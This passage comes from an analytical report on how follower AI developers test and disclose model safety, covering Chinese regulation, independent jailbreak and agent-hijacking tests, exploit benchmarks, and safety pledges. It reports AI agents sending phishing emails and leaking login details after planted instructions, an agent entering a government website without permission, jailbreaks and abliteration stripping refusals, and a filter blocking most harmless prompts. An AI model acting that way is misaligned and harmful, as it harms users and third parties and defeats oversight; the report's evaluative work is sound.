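| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No public mention | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No public mention | F |
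| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No public mention | F |

For Qwen 3.5 Max, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3, the entries for the other three areas are also "Not Mentioned". The Future of Life Institute found no public bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who find flaws) at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. It had so little information that its summary page gives the three Chinese companies the same recommendations, word for word.

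### Meta's report

Meta's safety report on Muse Spark shows how much a follower can publish, with more than fifty pages on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone carry out one of the attacks Meta had anticipated. Meta therefore rated the unprotected model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. After adding safeguards, it judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower" and released the model on that basis.

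Meta also explained how hard it had tried to bring out the model's abilities. For chemical and biological questions, its testers used a version that had not been trained to refuse. In a hacking benchmark, they gave the model the tools a human hacker would use and up to 30 attempts at each challenge. They ran some sensitive weapons tests on an isolated computer cluster without outside tools, and Meta described those results as a lower bound on what the model could do. This caveat is useful because readers would otherwise take a low score as evidence that the model could do no better.

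Eight outside organisations contributed, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. They finished before Meta's staff began using the model widely. A report like this covers all four steps from citing a technique to acting on a test result.

Outsiders still have to take a good deal on trust. Meta decided for itself that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and the institute's reviewers complained that it does not disclose its thresholds and had published no evaluation of manipulation. Despite these gaps, outsiders can read and criticise the evidence that Meta has published. Judging by the documents, Meta is further from the companies with an F than its D+ for risk assessment suggests.

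### Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral

Z.ai comes closest to making a safety claim without evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations. This matters because if a developer changes a model after testing it, the results are for a different model from the one it releases. But Z.ai gave no details of the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they covered severe risks, such as help with nerve agents, or minor ones, such as rude language.

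The technical report on GLM-5 includes a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment, because Z.ai presented it as a measure of what the model can do. A high score presented this way only helps sell the model. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess cyber risks from Claude Opus 4.7, comparing the result with those of earlier models to judge how much more dangerous the new one might be.

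None of this clearly shows that Z.ai is trying to look safer than it is. It was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, and it said plainly that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. A company trying to mislead people about its safety would have had good reason to skip that question. The reviewers also found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products.

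Alibaba appears to do more safety work than its model documents describe. The reviewers praised its disclosure of misaligned behaviour and noted that it has a safety team for the Qwen models and a company-wide security team. But the grading sheets contain no dangerous-capability evaluation for Qwen 3.5 Max, and Alibaba's few sentences on data for Qwen3 would do little to reassure a cautious customer. Alibaba may have tested Qwen for help with weapons without reporting it, but these documents don't claim that it has.

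Mistral is the clearest example of silence on safety. It has no published safety framework, and the grading sheets record no dangerous-capability evaluation for Mistral Large 3. The reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI. The leaders may be badly wrong, but the company is not using a safety technique to gain trust.

### DeepSeek-R1's safety appendix

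DeepSeek's record varies too much between models for a single verdict on the company. Its report on DeepSeek-V3 cited constitutional AI without connecting it to safety. The company did make that connection with DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a second stage of reinforcement learning intended to make the model more helpful and more harmless. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025 with a long safety appendix. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models.

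The appendix, which also accompanies the *DeepSeek-R1* report, begins by describing a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The filter compares each user's question with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven written standards, covering matters such as weapons, cybercrime, privacy and local law. DeepSeek-V3 judges whether the answer breaks any of them, and the service can then withdraw it. This saves computation because most conversations never reach the second stage, but a dangerous question that contains none of the keywords would presumably get through unexamined.

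DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across the two languages. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each answer as safe, unsafe or a bare refusal, and reports that the model's labels matched human ones in more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek preferred answers that explained the danger to ones that only declined.

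| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to about 280 of the 1,120 questions, the worst result in the comparison. The filter reduced that to about 95, slightly better than o1 and Claude. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing both figures, since it could have accurately reported only the far more flattering result for its own service.

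People who download R1 do not get the filter, so the first row applies to them. DeepSeek advises them to build a similar filter, which a hospital or bank may well do, but someone who wants help with a crime will not.

DeepSeek describes these results more favourably than they warrant. The main text calls R1's built-in safety "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's, but the appendix places both models in a group it calls "relatively unsafe". DeepSeek also writes that R1 performs exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. With the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions, a lower rate than any other company's model. Without the filter, the rate was 28.9%, the highest of all. The full table makes this difference clear, but a journalist or official who reads only the summary might attribute the filter's effect to the model.

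Security Boulevard reported that DeepSeek's models did slightly better than o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests. That is true of the average over six public benchmarks when R1's filtered score is used: 95.0 for R1, 93.6 for o1 and 92.2 for GPT-4o. Without the filter, R1 averaged 85.9, the lowest in the comparison.

Most of that fall comes from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, on which R1 scored 89.3 with the filter and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek explains that R1 did badly on copyright questions, for instance by supplying the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked. This probably explains part of the fall, and few people would worry about song lyrics. But it can't explain the 28.9% in DeepSeek's own test, which puts copyright in a different category.

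DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages and tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. R1's safety score did not fall below DeepSeek's threshold for high risk in any language, even without the filter. The jailbreaks, however, significantly increased the rate of harmful answers from every model tested, Security Boulevard reported. Guo and colleagues warn that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable.

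The questions measured whether R1 would give a harmful answer, not how much that answer would help someone cause harm. A vague paragraph about pathogens and an expert protocol could each count as one unsafe answer. The main tests were therefore not dangerous-capability evaluations, and they provide little evidence about whether R1 could give a novice the skill to poison people. DeepSeek also acknowledged that further training could remove R1's safeguards, but Casper and colleagues found no report that DeepSeek had tested this.

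DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and copied some of the benchmark results from a public website in April, so those results cannot have influenced the decision to release it. DeepSeek may have run other tests beforehand, but the published evidence does not show that any test result delayed or changed the release.

Even so, the appendix suggests that DeepSeek made a sincere effort to make R1 safe, though with serious omissions. The company trained R1 partly for harmlessness, tested the result in several ways, and published results in which its own model came last.

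DeepSeek does not seem to make such disclosures routinely. By 3 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no dangerous-capability evaluation for DeepSeek V4, and no account of how DeepSeek might have drawn out the model's abilities. DeepSeek had released V4 less than eight weeks earlier, and the *Nature* appendix appeared about eight months after R1. A similar document for V4 could follow, but people were already using the model without one.

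### What Chinese regulators see

Chinese companies' models may still have been tested where their entries are blank. Binding rules issued in 2023 require developers in China to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before they offer a generative AI service to the public. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It is formally voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute describes it as the benchmark that companies follow in practice, because regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has met the binding rules. Penalties under China's binding rules for AI and data can include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and suspension of the service.

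A Chinese developer therefore has a strong reason to test its model but much less reason to tell the public about the tests. The results go to a regulator and need not appear in a model card. American companies have relied more on voluntary commitments and public documents, which are easiest for people compiling an outside index to find. The institute tried to correct for this difference by giving its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules, but it could not give them the assessment results.

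The content of the assessments is partly known from TC260-003, the document that preceded the current standard. It divides risks into five main categories with 31 subcategories. The main categories are content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as theft of trade secrets, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) uses 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English to cover these risks.

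Some of this overlaps with what people elsewhere mean by safety. A model that passes should be less likely to insult minorities, leak personal data or give reckless medical advice. Other parts serve political control, and a model can score well on them by refusing to discuss the government. Even if the developer published a high pass rate, it would be hard to interpret without the results for each category.

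More importantly, according to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule or national standard in China explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced models or specifies how to assess them. Meta's report covers these risks at length. A developer in China could pass the required assessment without finding out whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

Chinese authorities have begun to address the gap. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular safety testing and calls for attention to the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but its clause on what developers must evaluate covers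 only help with cyberattacks. So DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai may each have put thousands of questions to their models for the regulator without running any test of the kind the institute was looking for.

The assessment also applies to a service offered to the public, including its filters. With a filter like the one DeepSeek describes, a company could presumably pass even if the underlying model often gave unsafe answers. Users of the company's app in China would get the version the regulator had approved, but someone abroad who downloaded the weights would get the model without the filter and could learn little from the Chinese assessment about how it behaves.

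## What do independent tests of their models find?

Outside testers can run an open-weight model themselves and measure what its developer left out of the model card. They have found that several of the fast followers' recent models refuse requests when the user states a criminal purpose. Some of these models will still do dangerous work when the user states no purpose, and some give in under mild pressure. Carelessness is one of several possible explanations.

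### GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 three weeks after the company released it in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had advertised the model's coding ability as roughly between those of two recent Claude models, but CAISI's own software engineering test did not support this claim. Z.ai had published no safeguard results for CAISI to check.

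CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Many computer security tasks are useful to both defenders and attackers, so CAISI gave every request a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of the requests, even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark built at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a version of V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and tries to turn a known flaw in it into a working attack. Nothing in the task suggests a crime. Each attempt could run to 300 messages, so the model had plenty of chances to stop. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused a quarter of such requests would get through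 ten without refusing only about one time in eighteen. All ten tasks involve the same software, so the result is weak evidence of how the model treats other kinds of hacking.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but it complied much more often than the American models and gave more relevant detail than they did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its results don't show how useful they would be to someone trying to poison people.

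GLM-5.2 did best against agent hijacking, in which an outsider's planted instructions turn a model against its user. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

A developer that only cited a safety technique would probably not get these results. Someone trained GLM-5.2 to refuse, possibly another company, since a model can inherit refusals through its training data. The refusals hold up under some pressure, but in the cyber tests they seem to depend more on how a person describes a request than on what the model would provide, even though a working exploit is equally useful to a thief who doesn't mention the theft.

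We would expect this if Z.ai had trained the model on openly malicious requests, which are the easiest kind to write, buy or inherit. We would also expect it if Z.ai had decided that security professionals should be able to use the model for exploit work. Either way, Z.ai seems to have reached the second of the four steps, applying a technique to safety. We can't tell from CAISI's results whether it reached the third. Z.ai may have run tests like these and accepted the outcome, or it may never have run any.

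Commercial pressure might also explain some of the unevenness. A hijacked agent harms the customer using it, while dangerous help with biology harms other people. GLM-5.2 compares better with American models at resisting hijacking than at refusing dangerous biology requests, which would make sense if Z.ai had worked hardest on the problems its customers notice. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only one model.

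### DeepSeek, Kimi and the others

GLM-5.2 looks better when compared with earlier Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that R1 model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated office, the R1 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

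Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek's next generation in *Security Stress Test*, a study from the research non-profit FAR.AI. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on direct harmful requests, refusing all of them, but its safeguards failed almost completely under simple adversarial testing.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. It covers ExploitBench and a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It gives no ExploitBench average for the American models in its text, but Shen (2026) reported one of 76.2% in *China’s Kimi K3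 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On ExploitBench, it was never able to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

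These scores measure ability, and the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to obtain them. Kimi K3's low scores are therefore not evidence about the quality of its safeguards, though its lower ability does limit the damage that weak safeguards could allow. The two institutes commented only briefly on the safeguards, reporting that the safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting exploits or attacks.

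UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise describes its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards", apart from occasional refusals by V4 Pro. Missing safeguards matter more as these models catch up with the best closed ones in hacking ability. UK AISI estimated that they trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

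However, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot gave up some of the model's hacking ability for safety, which is a kind of evidence that a press release about RLHF does not provide.

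The model was still very capable. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It was the first open-weight model to do so. This is consistent with Moonshot's promise, which was only not to push the frontier forward, because Mythos 5 was not the most capable closed model by then. But a customer who took "curbs hacking ability" to mean the model was harmless would have been wrong.

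Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals were as brittle as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with nearly all of them under simple adversarial testing.

Western followers have had less of this scrutiny. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four closed models by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past each one's safeguards. The estimated cost was under $300 for both xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, so it estimated that breaking either would cost more than $14,000.

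The evidence on Mistral is old and general. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open-weight models, including Mistral Large 2 and models from Alibaba, Meta, Google and OpenAI, and found them profoundly susceptible to manipulation. These results are weak evidence about Mistral's current models, in either direction.

### Do weak safeguards mean a careless developer?

A model that gives in easily is not reliable evidence that its company did not try to make it safe. Careful companies do not always get clearly better results, and the tests do not always treat careful and careless companies alike.

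Some models may fail these tests because resisting a determined attacker is very hard. FAR.AI rejects this excuse, saying that every weakness it found belongs to a known type and that other developers already run defences against each type in their products. The two models that held up show that a developer can do much better than Grok 4.5 did. But FAR.AI also says that the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, and a follower that is six months behind and short of staff has not had that long. Gemini's result also makes it harder to infer from a poor test result that a developer adopted safety techniques in name only. Google publishes far more about its testing than most followers do, yet testers still broke its model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

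The defences that worked also have several layers, including filters and monitoring as well as refusal training. UK AISI points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer impose filters and monitoring on everyone who uses the model. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models includes this difference, since CAISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through their public services, with filters on, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no filter.

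That is a fair test of what a criminal can get from each model, because a criminal can run GLM-5.2 without a filter but can't do that with Claude. But it is a poor measure of how hard the companies tried to prevent unsafe answers, because it leaves out filters such as DeepSeek's, which cut R1's unsafe answers by about two-thirds in the company's own tests. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' own services might have given different results.

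*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small study, came closer to separating the model's refusals from the filter's by comparing the bare weights with Moonshot's own service. The bare model refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4% of harmless ones. Moonshot's service rejected 98% of the unsafe prompts and 70% of the harmless ones, a difference Agarwal attributes to the company's filter. The figures are rough because one person carried out the audit and the two versions also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering. Still, the filter appears to have added modest protection while blocking most of the harmless prompts.

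Open weights can't be the whole explanation, though. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could add any filter. CAISI's 2025 comparison also included gpt-oss, an American model with open weights. CAISI reports only the combined 8% figure for the four American models. If that is a plain average, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three never complied. That would be about a third of DeepSeek's rate. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12% for the American models, which would make the gap wider if gpt-oss falls within it.

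A developer that knows its filters won't be included with a model's weights can take that into account before releasing them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI researchers say that the results of their tampering tests contributed to the decision to release the model. They expected it to add only slightly to the biological risk from open models already available.

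A developer may also disagree with the tester about what counts as harmful. This is a serious possibility for ExploitBench, since companies pay people to write exploits to find out which flaws need fixing first. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, and a model that refused all exploit work would be little use for that. A developer could also disagree with CAISI about some biology questions, because CAISI chose which ones to call sensitive and keeps the list private.

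The disagreement over which requests are harmful is narrower than it looks. In October 2026 China proposed controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities, so the Chinese government evidently sees a danger in these uses too. Different values also can't explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refuse a plain request and then grant it under pressure. If the developers trained the models to refuse that request, they had already judged it harmful.

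The evaluators have interests of their own. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and when CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official who wants Washington to weaken China's AI developers, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025. It also says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. Because CAISI's superiors control when results are published, the results can give a lopsided impression even if every measurement is honest.

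CAISI's reports also vary in what they cover. The December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking covers ability and political censorship but not safeguards against misuse, and the May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers ability and cost. The official record on Chinese safeguards is therefore less complete than one might expect from five reports.

There is less reason to doubt the measurements themselves. CAISI reported GLM-5.2's good results along with the bad ones and disclosed which models had filters. The British institute, which answers to a different government, also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of Chinese models. FAR.AI found severe weaknesses in American models as well as in DeepSeek's. Political interests probably affect which developers are tested, and whom they are compared with, more than they affect the results. This selection helps companies such as Mistral,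 because untested developers have no failures on record.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Some of the necessary testing has begun. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 54 models with the same attempts to obtain help with chemical weapons. The results differ widely even among closed models, with a single attempt succeeding 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also penalises models for refusing harmless requests, so a developer can't score well with a filter that blocks nearly everything. The index separates refusals by the model from refusals by the service around it.

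*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models came out worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. Openness could explain this result, but so could carelessness at the companies that release weights. Only differences among open models can separate the two explanations, so a test of the excuse about open weights would compare open models of similar ability with each other, all without filters, and then test each again through its developer's own service.

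Disagreement about harm is easier to remove. Testers could use only requests that the developer's usage policy forbids, so that every failure counts as a failure by the developer's own standard. Testers from several countries could fix the list of models and requests before anyone sees a result, to limit the influence of national interests.

The excuse that a problem was too difficult to fix is the hardest to test, because a single result can't distinguish a company that tried and failed from one that never tried. Testing successive versions of a model can show the difference. Suppose testers privately report a weakness to two developers, both of whom could fix it with a known defence at modest cost. If one fixes it by the next release and the other leaves it alone, difficulty doesn't explain the second developer's result. If both try and the weakness remains, difficulty is probably the reason.

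## Have safety claims been used to avoid regulation or reassure users?

Two followers, Mistral and Z.ai, promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks and had not done so two years later. Mistral now advertises its latest model's refusal rate to business customers. It is much harder to find a follower telling a legislator that RLHF or constitutional training makes a law unnecessary. This matters because a company can make a hollow safety claim without using it to avoid regulation or reassure users.

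### What companies tell legislators

By 2023, critics were accusing AI companies of using safety claims to avoid regulation or reassure users. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece about the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, dismissed methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a "safety veneer". It drew on safety engineering to argue that more reliable software is not necessarily safer, because harm often comes from how software interacts with people and other systems. AlgoSoc also accused OpenAI, a leader in the field, of asking politicians for regulation in public while quietly lobbying against it. But it gave no example of a company citing RLHF to a politician.

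The Future of Life Institute has summarised what the nine companies in its index said about particular safety laws. Among the followers, Meta has the longest record of opposition. In 2022 and 2023 it lobbied the EU to limit the safety rules in the AI Act and to exempt open-source systems. In 2024 it lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill. In 2025 it opposed New York's RAISE Act through trade groups and asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Meta argued that the rules were too broad, would hold back innovation and would differ from state to state.

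None of the institute's entries on these laws mentions RLHF or constitutional training. The entries are short summaries and a submission to a legislature can be long, so a company may have cited one of these techniques somewhere. But the entries would probably include it if it had been a main argument.

The closest argument in the index comes from OpenAI, which in 2025 urged California's governor to align the state with federal and global safety guidelines and not add requirements of its own. OpenAI was arguing that existing safety frameworks, not safety training, made new rules redundant. This seems more useful to a lobbyist than an argument about training, because a signed commitment at least looks like a substitute for a law. Legislators considering mandatory tests want to know who tests the model and what happens if it fails, and they can't learn either from being told that a company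 used RLHF.

Chinese companies can influence the rules more directly, by helping to draft them. DeepSeek helped draft the national standard for assessing generative AI services, and Alibaba helped draft the binding standard on labelling AI-generated content. The assessment standard does not mention the risks of the most advanced models. This omission benefits DeepSeek, which publishes no tests for those risks. But governments commonly ask companies to help write technical standards, and the list of drafters does not show what DeepSeek argued for.

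### Signed pledges and published frameworks

The clearest promises date from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and China’s Zhipu.ai among expanded signatories*, 16 developers, including Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), committed to publishing safety frameworks. In July 2025 the EU completed its Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Paris Call, a declaration by governments and companies, followed in November 2026.

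| Company | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | Paris Call | Framework published by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signed | Declined | Not signed | Yes |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Not signed | Yes |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| Z.ai | Signed | No public stance | Not signed | No |
| Alibaba | Not signed | No public stance | Not signed | No |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No public stance | Not signed | No |

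Signatures are a poor guide to what these companies publish. Mistral signed all three documents but has no published framework, while Meta refused to sign the EU Code but has published far more about its testing than any other follower in the table. Officials who treated signatures as evidence of good practice would wrongly rank Mistral above Meta.

Mistral and Z.ai have each failed to keep a public promise, made to governments at Seoul, to publish a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek made no such promise, so they are less open to criticism on this point, although a DeepSeek model may be just as dangerous as a Mistral one.

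Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which suggests that the company's failure is not simple indifference. Few companies trying to escape regulation would ask for a ban on the technology they are racing to build, though he may also have thought a ban was unlikely, in which case signing carried little risk for him. The index's reviewers criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving extreme risks to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". Reliance on the government may also explain Z.ai's missing framework, since a company that already files safety assessments with the Chinese authorities may see little point in writing a second set of rules for foreign readers.

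The EU Code may require Mistral to have a framework as well. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the Code, signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" commit to adopting one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this category currently covers models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

Mistral says it trained its newest model, Mistral Large 4, on a 10-megawatt cluster. If the cluster holds about 7,000 chips, each performing $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, training on it would reach the threshold in about six weeks. These hardware figures are rough assumptions, but they make it hard to presume that Mistral is too small for the rule to apply. Mistral could also have adopted a framework without publishing it.

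### Mistral's record and its reasons

Mistral has mostly opposed regulation openly. In late 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the company argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models largely alone. The final law set requirements for models anyway. By 2025, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was saying that European regulation was far from ideal but in a "workable state" and was not Europe's biggest problem. Mistral's Seoul pledge could hardly have been a way to avoid the AI Act, because EU governments gave the law final approval the same week.

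Mensch has given similar reasons for years. In an earlier interview he said there was little scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk or that language models could help produce biological weapons. In February 2026 he told *Le Monde* that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". He thought the greater near-term danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and he accused some large companies of exaggerating other dangers to get rules that would shut out smaller rivals.

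Mistral repeated the accusation in September 2026, when several American AI leaders were calling for a slowdown. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reports that Mistral accused some companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position. Two weeks later, Mensch said that the American safety debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", as quoted in Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026). He could point to some recent incidents, including one in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission. But the day before he spoke, OpenAI had cancelled a release because the model did not meet its safety standards, which is hard to describe as negligence.

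These opinions are convenient for a company that is smaller than its American rivals and gives away its weights. They are also an odd choice for a company that wants credit for safety, since it gains little by saying the danger is exaggerated. But Mensch also told CNBC that companies need systems to contain AI agents, because agents with many tools can do unexpected things, and that Mistral gives its customers software to monitor the agents. This fits Mistral's 2023 position that the risk lies mainly in how people use a model.

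The documents that Mistral has signed don't fit with this. The Seoul commitments are about severe risks, and the Paris Call lists biological and nuclear misuse and loss of control among its concerns. If Mensch still thinks the evidence for such dangers is weak, Mistral has promised to manage risks that its own chief executive doubts. He may have changed his mind about some of them. Or Mistral may have signed because signing took little effort and refusing would have drawn attention, which would be the kind of ceremony that Meyer and Rowan described.

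If the term "cover" is extended from techniques to pledges, Mistral's Seoul pledge meets two of the three conditions, because Mistral made a public promise about safety and has done little in public to keep it. The third condition can only be inferred. Being named beside Google and OpenAI as a responsible developer probably helped a young company, but a contract bid or a letter to a minister that cited the pledge would be stronger evidence.

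### What the Paris Call commits developers to

Signatories agreed to the Paris Call on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. Of the six followers in the table, only Mistral appears on either list.

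The declaration contains four undertakings that would matter for Mistral, and some are much firmer than others:

- Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements".
- They will build ways to shut down model operations "within their control".
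- They acknowledge the risk from people who remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means editing the weights so that the model no longer refuses.

The first commitment has no escape clause, but it covers only known risks. A developer that has never tested whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent has no results to disclose. The commitment therefore places the greatest burden on the companies that already test the most, unless someone also requires the others to test.

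The second, a promise to act in line with existing practice, could require very little of Mistral, because the index lists no outside testing of Mistral Large 3 before its release. The third cannot affect copies that people have already downloaded. The fourth is only an acknowledgement, but it is useful because a company that has signed it can't easily claim later that it had not thought about people stripping the refusals out of its models.

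Other parts of the declaration are stronger. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and they commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk and sets no deadline for developers to meet any of these commitments.

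The declaration is less than a month old, so it is too early to conclude that Mistral signed it in name only. The safety documents for Mistral's next large model will be a fair test. If they include standardised results and name an outside evaluator, the pledge will have had some effect.

### What Mistral tells business customers

Mistral said little about the safety of Mistral Large 3, but its sales material for Mistral Large 4 makes a safety claim. In its October 2026 post announcing the release of the weights, under the slogan "Built for Coders, Trusted by Defenders", Mistral wrote that "safety has improved alongside capability". As evidence, it said the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, more than any other open model Mistral measured.

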